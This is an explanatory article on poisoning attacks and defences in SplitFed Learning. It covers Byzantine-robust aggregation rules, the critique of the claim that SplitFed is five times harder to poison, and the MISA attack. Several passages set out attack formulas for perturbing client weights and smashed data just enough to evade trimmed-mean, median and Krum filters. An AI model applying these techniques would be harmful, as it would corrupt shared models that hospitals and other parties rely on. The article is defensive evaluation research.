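# Evaluating poisoning defences for SplitFed Learning, and what a standard benchmark of attacks on distributed learning would need

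## How SplitFed Learning works and where it can be poisoned

SplitFed Learning (SFL) trains one neural network on data from many parties that do not want to pool it. Each party, called a client, runs the network's first layers on its own data. A central server runs the remaining layers, and a second server averages the clients' layers. *SplitFed* (Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method for settings such as hospitals and small medical devices, where records are sensitive and computing power is often too limited for a whole network.

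SplitFed Learning relies on every client following the protocol. A malicious client can instead send corrupted material during training to make the resulting model err, which is called poisoning. Researchers have proposed many defences, most of them borrowed from an older, related method. Judging whether a defence works requires knowing what clients and servers exchange in each round, and which server receives what.

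### Federated learning and split learning

The older relative is federated learning, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed for mobile phones. In each round a server sends the current model to a random selection of clients. Each client trains the whole model on its own data for a few passes and returns the result, and the server takes a weighted average:

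w ← Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ

Here wₖ is the model that client k returns, nₖ is its number of training examples and n is the total. This rule is called federated averaging (FedAvg). The raw data stay on the phones and differ from one phone to the next, because people photograph different things. Such data are called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). They complicate every defence, because an honest client with unusual data can send an update that looks like an attack.

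Federated learning requires each client to run the full model, which many devices cannot do. Split learning avoids this by dividing the network between the client and a server. In the simplest configuration, the client runs the network up to a chosen layer, called the cut layer, and sends that layer's outputs to the server, which runs the rest. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) describes several configurations for medical institutions, including one in which the labels also stay with the client. Training is slow because clients take turns with the server, leaving all but one idle.

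### One round of SplitFed

SplitFed keeps the network divided between clients and server, and lets the clients work in parallel. It uses two servers: the main server trains the layers after the cut (the server-side model), and the fed server combines the client-side models. *MISA* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2023), a study of an attack on SplitFed, describes the training round, which is divided into slightly finer steps below.

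1. The fed server broadcasts the current client-side model g to the clients.
2. Each client passes a batch of inputs x through g and obtains the outputs of the cut layer, z = g(x). These outputs are the smashed data.
3. The client uploads the smashed data z and the labels y to the main server.
4. The main server passes z through the server-side model h, compares the prediction h(z) with y, and computes the gradient of the loss twice: once for the weights of h and once for z itself.
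5. The main server uses the first gradient to update h and sends the second back to the client.
6. The client carries the backward pass through its own layers, updates their weights and uploads them to the fed server.
7. The fed server combines all the client-side models into one, and the next round begins.

Two of these steps can involve an aggregation rule, the formula a server uses to combine what came from different clients. The fed server always needs one in step 7, while the main server needs one in step 5 only in some variants.

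Thapa and colleagues proposed two variants. In SFLV1, the main server processes every client's smashed data in parallel on separate copies of the server-side model, then averages the results with the same weights nₖ/n as FedAvg. In SFLV2, the main server processes clients one at a time in random order, updating a single server-side model after each forward and backward pass, without averaging. The client side works the same way in both.

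In SFLV1, the main server has a set of gradients, one per client, so a defender can replace their average with a median or a trimmed mean. These rules can't be used at the main server in SFLV2, because it updates its model on each client's smashed data in turn. A malicious client's data change the model immediately, and the next client trains against the changed model. A defence at the main server therefore has to inspect the smashed data before using them.

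The variants also differ in accuracy when there is no attack. With five clients, Thapa and colleagues trained the network AlexNet on FMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and recorded a best test accuracy of 86% under SFLV1 and 81% under SFLV2. On HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion images, AlexNet did better under SFLV2 (74.9%) than under SFLV1 (70.5%). Another network, ResNet18, performed almost equally well on HAM10000 under both variants, with 79% under SFLV1 and 79.2% under SFLV2.

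Federated learning can differ in accuracy from both SplitFed variants, SFLV1 and SFLV2. *Convergence Analysis of Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data* (2023) treats SFLV1 as a practical implementation of ordinary parallel federated learning, with the same update rule and convergence results. Yet when Thapa and colleagues trained LeNet, a small network, on CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class image dataset, they measured 69.4% accuracy under federated learning, 62.6% under SFLV1 and 63.8% under SFLV2. In that case, comparing attacked SplitFed with unattacked federated learning would wrongly attribute about six or seven points of lost accuracy to the attack.

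In the version without label sharing, the client holds the first and last layers, and the main server runs only the middle. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) calls this arrangement U-shaped. It protects the labels, but the main server cannot sort smashed data by class, which some defences require. The description that follows assumes the common version, in which clients upload their labels.

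### Four places to attack

A malicious client controls everything it computes and sends. *HealSplit* (Xie and Lyu, 2025) and *TOFD* (Xie, Huang and Lyu, 2026), which both propose defences for SplitFed, divide this control into the same four points of attack. In the formulas below, δ is whatever the attacker adds and K is the number of classes.

| What the client corrupts | Formula | Step | What the corruption reaches |
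|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | x′ = x + δ | 2 | Both halves of the model, by way of the smashed data |
| Labels | y′ = (y + δ) mod K | 3 | Both halves, by way of the loss |
| Smashed data | z′ = g(x) + δ | 3 | The server-side model, and the gradient that returns to the attacker |
| Client-side weights | θ′ = θ + δ | 6 | The client-side model that all clients receive next |

The "mod K" in the label formula makes the classes wrap around. With ten digits and a shift of one, a 3 becomes a 4 and a 9 becomes a 0. An attacker can also combine two or more of the four points, in eleven possible ways. Xie and Lyu call this multi-vector poisoning.

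The four give an attacker different amounts of freedom. Poisoned inputs must still pass through the client-side model, so they can produce only smashed data that the model can output. An attacker who alters the smashed data directly has no such limit, and could reproduce the effect of any poisoned input at the main server by sending the vector that input would have produced. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly distinguishes label flipping, which came from federated learning largely unchanged, from smash poisoning, which perturbs the smashed data and so exploits the split itself.

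The split also restricts the attacker. In SplitFed, a malicious client can upload arbitrary updates only for the client-side weights, whereas in federated learning it can do so for the whole model. An honest main server computes the gradient of the server-side model from z and y, which the client can falsify. The attacker can therefore influence that gradient but cannot set it directly, which is why Wan and colleagues describe the poisoning of the server-side model as indirect.

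In SplitFed, neither server sees all the evidence a defender could use to detect poisoning. The main server receives smashed data and labels but not the client-side weights, which are all the fed server receives. Neither server receives the raw inputs, and *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (2025), an overview of attacks on split learning, notes that this makes clean-label data poisoning especially hard to detect. In this kind of attack, the attacker subtly alters the inputs but leaves the labels correct.

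Xie and Lyu argue that defences from federated learning are much less effective in SplitFed because they assume access to every client's full update. This is a fair description of the problem, though the defences can still run. Wan and colleagues used three of them in SplitFed, and according to their formulas, each server applies the same rule to its own half of the model. Unless the two servers share information, a defender can't compare one client's behaviour across the halves.

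The formulas show where an attacker acts, but not how it chooses δ. Random noise and an optimised perturbation have the same formula but can do very different amounts of damage, so a description of an attack also needs to include how δ is chosen.

### What the attacker wants, and when it acts

*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) classifies attacks on federated learning by aim, and its definitions also apply to SplitFed. An untargeted attack is meant to lower accuracy on any test input. A targeted attack is meant to cause errors on particular inputs while keeping accuracy high on the rest. A backdoor is a targeted attack on inputs that contain a trigger, such as a small logo in the corner of an image.

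The point where an attack enters the system does not by itself determine the attack's aim. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, lists both data poisoning and model poisoning as either targeted or untargeted, and only backdoors as always targeted. An untargeted attack clearly lowers overall accuracy, but a successful backdoor leaves it almost unchanged, so a test that measures only overall accuracy would count the backdoor as a failed attack.

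Poisoning, which damages the model during training, also differs from evasion. In standard security usage, an evasion attack leaves the trained model intact and alters an input at test time so that the model gives a wrong output. Some papers on SplitFed use "evasion" for the effect of poisoning, which is confusing because the two call for different defences.

In the original SplitFed paper, Thapa and colleagues assumed that clients "behave honestly while training" and submit adversarial inputs only at test time, and that servers are curious about private data but do not tamper with anything. One of their protective measures, a layer of calibrated noise in the client-side model, hides private data and may also help against altered test inputs. The paper does not address clients that behave dishonestly during training, so it offers no evidence either way on whether SplitFed resists poisoning.

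### The aggregation rules

Most defences that researchers have tried in SplitFed are aggregation rules from federated learning. These rules are called Byzantine-robust, where a Byzantine participant is one that may behave in any way. Suppose five clients each send a single number as their update. The four honest clients send 1, 2, 3 and 7, which average 3.25, and the malicious client sends 100.

Plain averaging, or FedAvg with equal weights, gives 113/5 = 22.6. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single malicious participant who knows the other updates can make any fixed weighted sum equal any value it chooses. To force the average in the example to −50, the fifth client sends −263.

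*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two rules that treat each weight of the model separately. The trimmed mean sorts the clients' values, discards equally many from the top and the bottom, and averages the rest. With one discarded at each end, the example leaves 2, 3 and 7, whose mean is 4. The median takes the middle value, 3. Both stay near the honest average, but the attacker still has some influence. If it had sent 7 instead of 100, the trimmed mean would still have been 4, and the fifth client would not have looked odd. Attacks designed to defeat these rules similarly stay close enough to the honest updates to survive the filter.

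Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, selects one client's whole update and ignores the others. For n clients of whom at most f are malicious, it scores each update by summing the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then picks the update with the lowest score. The proof of its robustness requires 2f + 2 < n. In the example, each score uses the two nearest neighbours. The number 2 scores 1 + 1 = 2, the numbers 1 and 3 score 5 each, and 7 scores 41, so Krum returns 2. It avoids the attacker but discards three honest contributions, which is a serious loss when clients hold different kinds of data.

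In *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), the server computes a reference update on its own small, clean dataset, called the root dataset. The server weights each client's update by its cosine similarity to the reference, counting negative similarities as zero, and rescales all updates to the reference's length before averaging them.

DnC (divide-and-conquer), from Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, samples some of the model's coordinates at random, finds the direction in which the clients' updates vary most, and discards the updates that lie farthest along that direction. It can repeat this with fresh samples, and it averages the updates that were kept every time.

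| Rule | Result for 1, 2, 3, 7, 100 | What the server needs besides the updates |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 22.6 | Each client's number of examples |
| Trimmed mean | 4 | A trimming level, at least the number of malicious clients |
| Median | 3 | Nothing |
| Krum | 2 | An upper bound on the number of malicious clients |
| FLTrust | The server's own value, if positive | A small clean dataset |
| DnC | 3.25 | The number of malicious clients, the fraction to filter, the sample size and the number of repetitions |

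DnC's perfect score is weak evidence that it works well, because the outlier is enormous and a single number can vary in only one direction. The FLTrust result is also specific to this toy case. When a client's update is a single number, it has no direction beyond its sign, so rescaling turns every positive update into the server's own. Real updates have thousands or millions of coordinates, and the rules differ there for reasons that an example with five numbers cannot show.

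### What makes a comparison of defences fair

A comparison of defences is fair when every defence faces the same attacker and is tuned with equal care, the information each one needs is stated, and the measure used to score them favours none of them.

"The same attacker" means the same number of malicious clients, the same points of attack and the same knowledge. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr distinguish four kinds of attacker by whether the attacker knows the honest clients' updates and whether it knows the server's aggregation rule. The perturbation can differ between defences. In their attacks on Krum using MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one perturbation direction raised accuracy by 4.7 points and another lowered it by 24.1, so a test using only the first would have made Krum look immune.

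An attacker of equal strength must therefore be free to adapt to each defence. Their own test of DnC met this standard, because they designed an attack against it with full knowledge of the algorithm. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, that attack did 6.1 points of damage, the most of any they tried.

How defences are tuned can decide a comparison between them. In the five-number example, the trimmed mean is 22.6 if it discards nothing, 4 if it discards one value from each end, and 3 if it discards two from each end. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr set the trimming level to the true number of malicious clients. This favours the trimmed mean, but it is reasonable if rival defences get the same help. If a new defence is carefully tuned and the old ones are left at their defaults, the results mostly reflect the difference in tuning.

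Tuning of this kind also relies on information that a real server may lack. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studies a server that knows neither the attackers' strategy nor their number. In that setting, the number of attackers would have to be guessed in order to use Krum, the trimmed mean or DnC. FLTrust does not need this number, but it does need clean data. In SplitFed it would also need an additional, trusted client, because computing a reference update for the client-side model requires a full forward and backward pass, and neither server holds both halves of the network. Such a requirement does not disqualify a defence, but readers need to know about it to weigh the defence's results.

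An unfair comparison is hardest to notice when it comes from the choice of measure. Yin and colleagues point out that a server which always outputs zero is unaffected by any attack, but useless. Wan and colleagues' results show a milder version of this problem in an attack on SplitFed, using CIFAR-10 and 20 malicious clients out of 100. Krum gave a less accurate model than the trimmed mean both without an attack (52.13% against 73.78%) and under attack (36.94% against 40.81%). Yet Krum looks more than twice as robust when judged by the drop in accuracy, because it lost 15.19 points and the trimmed mean lost 32.97.

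Cao and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each defence with the accuracy of FedAvg when nobody attacks. The defended model should match that accuracy both without an attack, which they call fidelity, and under attack, which they call robustness. A defence therefore can't look robust just because its accuracy was already low before the attack. For SplitFed, the corresponding reference is plain averaging in the same variant, with the same network and cut layer, because in Thapa and colleagues' results accuracy changes by several points when only the variant changes.

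## Is SplitFed harder to poison than federated learning? The fivefold claim and the MISA attack

SplitFed should be harder to poison than federated learning, because a malicious client can overwrite only the layers before the cut. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2022), in *Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning*, ran the first experiments on this question and concluded that poisoning reduces accuracy five times less in SplitFed than in federated learning. The following year, Wan and colleagues published MISA, an attack intended to overturn that conclusion. The two results contradict each other less than they seem to, because the figure of five holds only when clients run a small part of the network, and Wan and colleagues never attacked a federated system for comparison.

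Khan and colleagues based their hypothesis on the number of weights an attacker can alter. If an attacker shifts every weight by 0.01, no single weight looks odd, but the whole update moves a distance of 0.01 × √d, where d is the number of weights. This distance is 1 for ten thousand weights and 10 for a million. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had already pointed out that the theoretical error bounds of robust aggregation rules depend on d, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. A SplitFed client holds fewer weights than a federated learning client, so an attacker should be able to move its update less without being detected.

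### The optimised attack

To test this, Khan and colleagues took an attack that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, who are also co-authors of the SplitFed study, had designed for federated learning. Every malicious client sends the same update:

∇ᵐ = ∇ᵇ + γ∇ᵖ

Here ∇ᵇ is the mean of the honest clients' updates, ∇ᵖ is a fixed direction of perturbation, and γ sets how far the attacker goes in that direction. For ∇ᵖ, Khan and colleagues used the negative standard deviation of the honest updates, computed separately for each weight. The attacker therefore pushes hardest on the weights where honest updates vary most, which is where a large deviation is hardest to notice.

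The attacker then chooses γ to maximise the distance between ∇ᵇ and the aggregation rule's output. Against Krum, this means finding the largest γ at which Krum still selects the malicious update. The trimmed mean and the median never reject a whole update, so against them the attacker looks for the γ that moves the output farthest.

The example of five clients from the previous section shows how this works against the trimmed mean. The honest values 1, 2, 3 and 7 have a mean of 3.25 and a standard deviation of about 2.28. With γ = 1, the attacker sends 3.25 − 2.28 = 0.97. The trimmed mean discards 0.97 as the lowest value and 7 as the highest, and averages 1, 2 and 3 to get 2. This result is 1.25 below the honest mean because 0.97 was discarded in place of 1. The cruder attack of sending 100 moved the result by only 0.75. In a real network, the attacker shifts each weight slightly in this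 way every round.

### What Khan and colleagues measured

Khan and colleagues simulated 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and assumed that the attacker knows both the honest clients' updates and the aggregation rule. They trained two networks, AlexNet and VGG11, on CIFAR-10 with identically distributed data. They split AlexNet after its first, second or third max-pooling layer (a layer that shrinks the image), and VGG11 after its second, third or fourth. They also trained a small four-layer network on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes. FEMNIST is non-IID because each client holds one person's handwriting. Each round used 100 clients drawn at random from about 3,500.

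The table gives the accuracy drop in percentage points, meaning clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack. The number in brackets is the federated drop divided by the SplitFed drop.

| Dataset and network | Rule | Federated | SplitFed, first cut | SplitFed, second cut | SplitFed, third cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | Trimmed mean | 47 | 14.68 (3.2) | 40.93 (1.1) | 46 (1.0) |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | Median | 39.5 | 6.81 (5.8) | 36.92 (1.1) | 39.5 (1.0) |
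| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | Trimmed mean | 49.3 | 9.05 (5.4) | 29.39 (1.7) | 41.42 (1.2) |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | Median | 29.19 | 7.42 (3.9) | 26.34 (1.1) | 29.1 (1.0) |
| FEMNIST, small network | Trimmed mean | 18 | 0 | 2.3 (7.8) | 8 (2.3) |
| FEMNIST, small network | Median | 8 | 0 | 1.6 (5.0) | 5.2 (1.5) |

On CIFAR-10, the federated drop is about five times the SplitFed drop only at the first cut, where the four ratios run from 3.2 to 5.8 and average 4.6. Most of SplitFed's advantage is gone by the second cut, and by the third, the federated drop is at most 1.2 times the SplitFed drop. The FEMNIST ratios stay higher for longer, but at the second cut they are calculated from SplitFed losses of about two points, so a small measurement error could change them substantially.

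At VGG11's third cut, SplitFed was less accurate under attack than federated learning with both the trimmed mean and the median. With the trimmed mean, SplitFed's clean accuracy was 67%, against 73% for federated learning. The two systems lost almost the same amount, so the attack left SplitFed with 21% accuracy and federated learning with 26%. With the median, accuracy under attack was 26% for SplitFed and 32% for federated learning.

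Ratios close to 1 are to be expected at late cuts, given the architecture. Dachille, Huang and Liu (2024) note in *The Impact of Cut Layer Selection in Split Federated Learning* that moving the cut to the last layer turns SplitFed into ordinary federated averaging, because clients then hold the whole network. Moving it before the first layer gives centralised training, in which clients hold no weights and only hand over data. "SplitFed" therefore covers a range of systems, so a single ratio between it and federated learning is meaningless unless the position of the cut is given.

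Khan and colleagues recommended the first cut because it is robust and puts little load on client devices. Early cuts are also common in practice. *Data Heterogeneity and Forgotten Labels in Split Federated Learning* (2025) notes that Thapa and colleagues chose fairly shallow cuts arbitrarily, including one after AlexNet's second layer. The first column of SplitFed results is therefore the most relevant to real systems, and it is also where the design of the attack matters most.

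### What the fivefold figure leaves out

Khan and colleagues let the attacker alter only the weights that clients send to the fed server, not the smashed data or labels that go to the main server. Under that restriction, an early cut is bound to look safe. If the cut moved to the input, the attacker would have no weights to alter and the measured damage would be zero, even though the attacker could still send the main server any data. Khan and colleagues explained that they chose this restriction to allow a comparison with federated learning, and they suggested perturbing the smashed data as future work.

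They also list "no defence" among the conditions they studied, but they report drops only for the trimmed mean and the median. Without results for undefended plain averaging, readers cannot tell how much of SplitFed's resistance at the first cut comes from the split and how much from the aggregation rule.

A third gap is that Khan and colleagues fixed every random seed at 42, which makes the results reproducible but doesn't show how much they would vary with other seeds. Dachille and colleagues ran each of their attack-free experiments three times. On CIFAR-10 with IID data, the standard deviation was below half a point. With strongly non-IID data, one SplitFed configuration averaged 59.98% with a standard deviation of 11.99 points. Relying on a single seed is therefore most worrying for the FEMNIST results, although nobody has measured the spread under attack in this setting.

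Differences in training set-up can matter more than the random seed. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had earlier run the same attack on federated learning with the same two networks, averaging three runs. Their drops differ from those of Khan and colleagues by 3.5 to 11.7 points.

| Federated learning on CIFAR-10 | Shejwalkar and Houmansadr | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, trimmed mean | 45.8 | 49.3 |
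| AlexNet, median | 40.9 | 29.19 |
| VGG11, trimmed mean | 37.2 | 47 |
| VGG11, median | 34.5 | 39.5 |

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr used 50 clients instead of 100, larger batches and higher learning rates, so neither set of numbers is wrong. But the ratios depend heavily on which set is used as the federated reference. With the older figure for VGG11 under the trimmed mean, the ratio at the third cut would fall from 1.0 to 0.8, and SplitFed would look more fragile than federated learning. Mixing results from the two papers would not be a valid comparison, but the change does show that ratios near 1 are not enough to establish which system is more robust.

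The experiments do not show why the first cut is safer. Khan and colleagues attribute it to the smaller number of weights, and there is evidence that sending less of a model helps even without a split. *Resilience in Online Federated Learning* (Lari, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) examines a form of federated learning for linear regression in which clients share only a fraction of each update. This partial sharing, originally a way to reduce communication, also weakened attacks by clients that add noise to their updates.

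The position of the weights an attacker controls may matter as much as their number. *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (2023) reports that a backdoor's success depends on a small subset of layers, and gives an example in which one fully connected layer is decisive. Fully connected layers usually come late in an image classifier, so an early cut would put them on the server, where a client cannot overwrite them. This finding may not apply to the untargeted attacks that Khan and colleagues studied. Still, moving the cut changes both how many layers the attacker controls and which ones, and their experiments cannot separate the two effects.

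A control experiment could separate the effect of restricted access from the effect of the split itself. Malicious clients in ordinary federated learning would alter only the layers they would hold under SplitFed and train the rest honestly. If AlexNet then lost about 9 points instead of 49, restricted access to the weights would explain all of SplitFed's advantage.

### How MISA poisons both halves

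Wan and colleagues gave the attacker access to the smashed data. MISA is named after the misalignment it is meant to cause between the client-side and server-side models, which need to fit together for the network to work.

To reach the server-side model, the attacker replaces each smashed data point z that has label y with

ẑ = λz + (1 − λ)z̄ − 1.5σ

where z̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the smashed data with label y that the attackers hold. Wan and colleagues set λ to 0.05, so the new point is almost entirely the class average, shifted down by one and a half standard deviations. Suppose one coordinate has a class mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and the honest value is 2.4. The attacker sends 0.12 + 1.9 − 0.6 = 1.42. This is low, but within the range that honest clients might produce. The small share of the original point keeps the poisoned points from being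 identical, which would make them easy to detect.

For the client-side model, Wan and colleagues adapted Min-Sum, another attack by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, which does not require knowing the aggregation rule. The attacker again adds a perturbation γ∇ᵖ to the honest average. The attacker makes γ as large as possible while keeping the malicious model's summed squared distance to the honest models no greater than the largest such sum for any honest model. If a defender ranked clients by this distance, at least one honest client would look at least as suspicious as the attacker.

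In MISA, the attacker switches between three perturbation directions during training, rather than fixing one in advance as Shejwalkar and Houmansadr did. The attacker chooses between them using Thompson sampling, which tries options at random but increasingly favours those that have worked, here meaning those that turned the global model away from its previous course.

The second change is to the search for γ. The original search starts at a value γ₀ and moves up or down by γ₀/4, then γ₀/8, and so on. These moves add up to at most γ₀/2, so the search stays between 0.5γ₀ and 1.5γ₀ and misses the best value if γ₀ is badly chosen. MISA first finds a suitable starting point by binary search. If Khan and colleagues used the original procedure with a poor γ₀, their attack was weaker than it could have been, in either architecture.

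Wan and colleagues say they make minimal assumptions about what the attacker knows, and MISA does work without knowledge of the aggregation rule. But its formula for the client-side attack uses the models of all honest clients, and a client in SplitFed does not normally see what other clients upload. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also tested a version in which the attacker estimates honest behaviour from the malicious clients' own clean data. Wan and colleagues do not say whether they did the same.

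### What MISA achieved

Wan and colleagues trained a network with five convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 for 200 iterations, cutting it after the third. They used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, with moderately non-IID data. They compared MISA with the optimised attack as Khan and colleagues had applied it to SplitFed, and with three simpler attacks: label flipping, Gaussian noise, and inner product manipulation, in which malicious updates point against the honest average. The table gives accuracy drops in percentage points.

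| Rule | Optimised attack | Label flipping | Gaussian noise | Inner product manipulation | MISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 42.13 | 6.87 | 5.31 | 4.98 | 15.19 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.77 | 7.06 | 1.27 | 16.27 | 32.97 |
| Median | 30.78 | 7.03 | 1.24 | 12.26 | 37.86 |

MISA did the most damage under the trimmed mean and the median, but its lead over the optimised attack was modest, at 5.2 and 7.1 points. The optimised attack alters only client-side weights, yet it lowered SplitFed's accuracy by about 28 and 31 points. These losses are close to the 29.39 and 26.34 points that Khan and colleagues measured for AlexNet at the second cut. So the older attack was enough to show that SplitFed is vulnerable when clients hold a substantial part of the network. Under Krum, the optimised attack brought accuracy down to exactly 10%, the level of random guessing among ten classes, while MISA left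 it at 36.94%.

The comparison between the two attacks isn't quite even, because only the optimised attack requires knowledge of the server's aggregation rule. This makes MISA's lead under the trimmed mean and median more impressive, and its weaker result under Krum easier to understand.

The ablation study, in which Wan and colleagues ran each half of MISA alone, is better evidence for their idea of misalignment.

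| Accuracy drop in points | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server-side model only, through smashed data | 5.90 | 4.57 | 5.56 |
| Client-side model only, through weights | 4.82 | 29.96 | 22.66 |
| Sum of the two | 10.72 | 34.53 | 28.22 |
| Both together (MISA) | 15.19 | 32.97 | 37.86 |

Under Krum and the median, the joint attack did more damage than the sum of its two halves, by 4.5 and 9.6 points. Under the trimmed mean, it did 1.6 points less. Wan and colleagues wrote that MISA "usually" exceeds the sum and gave percentages only for the two rules where it does. They reported no repeated runs, so the shortfall of 1.6 points, and perhaps the excess of 4.5, could be chance. The median result is less likely to be chance. Adding an attack that does 5.56 points of damage by itself raised the damage from 22.66 to 37.86 points, as one would expect if the two corrupted halves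 of the model no longer fitted together. One could test this directly by pairing each corrupted half with a clean version of the other.

The two studies agree on the cut layer. Wan and colleagues moved the cut from the first to the fourth convolutional layer, and every attack became more effective as the cut went deeper. These attacks included MISA, whose attacker also uses the smashed data, so the benefit of an early cut is not entirely a result of restricting the attacker to client-side weights, although most of MISA's damage still comes through those weights.

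None of this contradicts Khan and colleagues' ratio, because Wan and colleagues did not train a federated system with the same network and data. Under MISA, SplitFed lost more than half its accuracy, falling from 72.79% to 34.93% under the median, but federated learning might have lost more. A federated result from another paper would not settle the question, because the answer would depend on which paper was chosen. MISA's drop of 37.86 points under the median is larger than the 34.5 that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr measured for VGG11 but smaller than Khan and colleagues' 39.5.

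### Two variants of SplitFed

The two studies also attacked different variants of SplitFed. Khan and colleagues say they do not cover SFLV1, the variant that aggregates server-side models, so they attacked SFLV2, which updates a single server-side model with each client's data in turn. In Wan and colleagues' formulas, the main server collects one gradient per client and applies the aggregation rule to these gradients. This matches SFLV1, except that a robust rule replaces the average.

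The SplitFed variant affects what a poisoner can do. With the trimmed mean or the median, which treat every weight separately, the best possible attack on federated learning is at least as damaging as the best possible attack on SFLV1, given the same clients and data. A malicious client in federated learning holds the whole network, so it can choose any false smashed data and labels, compute the server-side gradient they would produce, and send that gradient as part of its update. It can therefore copy any attack on SFLV1, and it can also send updates that no smashed data would generate.

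This argument fails for SFLV2, because poisoned smashed data affect the server-side model without passing through an aggregation rule, whereas a federated server applies its rule to every layer. An attack on the smashed data could therefore make SFLV2 more fragile than federated learning, even at an early cut. Neither study tested this, since Khan and colleagues used SFLV2 but did not poison the smashed data, and Wan and colleagues poisoned the smashed data in a system that filtered the resulting gradients.

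The argument also fails for Krum. In federated learning, Krum picks one client's complete network. In Wan and colleagues' system, each server applies Krum to its own half of the network, so the two servers may pick different clients. The two halves may then work poorly together even without an attack.

### Does non-IID data help the attacker?

Khan and colleagues concluded that attacks are stronger on identically distributed data. Wan and colleagues found the opposite. Accuracy fell less when the clients' data were more alike, though MISA still lowered it by about 20 points when the data were almost identically distributed.

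The two findings rest on different kinds of evidence. Wan and colleagues varied the mix of classes among clients and kept the dataset and network the same. Khan and colleagues varied the distribution by comparing CIFAR-10 with FEMNIST, which also changed the images, the number of classes and the network. They changed the attack too. In their first FEMNIST run, they kept the CIFAR-10 learning rate of 0.01 and poisoned every round, and accuracy fell below 10%. They then cut the learning rate to 0.001, started the attack after several rounds of training, and reported those milder results. If anything, their first run suggests that non-IID data helps the attacker.

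Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's experiments on federated learning support Wan and colleagues. Every attack had more impact as they made MNIST and Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, more non-IID, because malicious updates are harder to spot when honest ones already differ from one another.

Their work suggests another reason for the small losses on FEMNIST. When only 10 of 50 clients took part in each round on CIFAR-10, the optimised attack's damage to AlexNet under the trimmed mean fell by 31.8 points, because some rounds included few or no malicious clients. Khan and colleagues drew a new sample of clients each round for FEMNIST, but had only 100 clients for CIFAR-10. Part of the difference they attributed to the data may therefore come from client sampling.

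### Matching attackers across architectures

The choice of outcome can also bias a comparison. In a later study, *Reliable Short-Term Load Forecasting using Robust Federated Split Learning Framework*, Manzoor, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked one client in federated and split systems that predict electricity demand. In the federated system, the mean absolute error rose to 12 megawatts for all clients. In the split system, it stayed below 5 megawatts for the clients that were not attacked. That protection is useful to those clients, but the comparison includes the attacked client only in the federated system. It would also be surprising for a system that averages all clients' layers every round to contain the damage so completely, so the result may be due more to how that system shares its models than to the split itself.

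A valid comparison between architectures should keep everything else the same, including the network, division of data, number of clients, client sampling, aggregation rules and timing of the attack. *Evaluating Security and Robustness for Split Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* (2024) found that the number of clients, the size of the bottleneck and the type of split all affect SplitFed's robustness, so the comparison should state these too. It should also measure clean accuracy at every cut, at least for SFLV2. Dachille and colleagues found that SFLV2's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.30% at the earliest cut to 86.11% at the latest, while SFLV1's stayed near 86%.

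Dachille and colleagues used the Adam optimiser for SplitFed and plain stochastic gradient descent for federated learning. An optimiser is the method that turns gradients into weight changes. In theory, SFLV1 and federated averaging make identical updates, but on a non-IID version of Tiny ImageNet, federated averaging reached 28.33% accuracy and SFLV1 no more than 13.89%. The different optimisers may explain this gap, which is larger than many of the effects that poisoning studies try to measure.

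Matching the attackers is harder, because an attacker can do different things in each architecture. The simplest approach is to give both attackers control of the same share of clients, as Khan and colleagues did with 20%. This comparison is useful to a hospital network or phone company that wants to know which system would hold up better if a fifth of its devices were compromised. The SplitFed attacker would control fewer weights, but there is no reason to compensate for this, because it is a real property of the system.

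Matching the share of weights instead, as in the control experiment above, would help explain a difference between SplitFed and federated learning, but it would not help someone choose between them, because a federated attacker has no reason to spare the later layers. A count of weights also omits the smashed data and labels, which a SplitFed attacker can manipulate too.

With the share of clients fixed, each system should then face the strongest attack its design permits. In federated learning, this may be an optimised update to the whole network. In SplitFed, it may depend on the aggregation rule. Of the attacks that Wan and colleagues tried at a single cut, the one on the weights alone was strongest under Krum, while MISA was strongest under the trimmed mean and the median. Khan and colleagues applied the same attack to both systems, which favours whichever system the attack was not designed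 for.

The strongest attack found so far may not be the strongest possible. Researchers had spent several years refining attacks on federated learning before Khan and colleagues ran the first one on SplitFed, so SplitFed's smaller drop in accuracy could partly reflect less effort by attackers. A fair test would let the attacker do the same amount of searching and tuning in both systems, and would cover every channel through which a client can send data to a server. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence supports a narrower claim than the fivefold one, namely that SplitFed with an early cut loses much less accuracy than federated learning when attackers alter only client-side weights.

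## How to measure the damage: label flipping on digits and heartbeats

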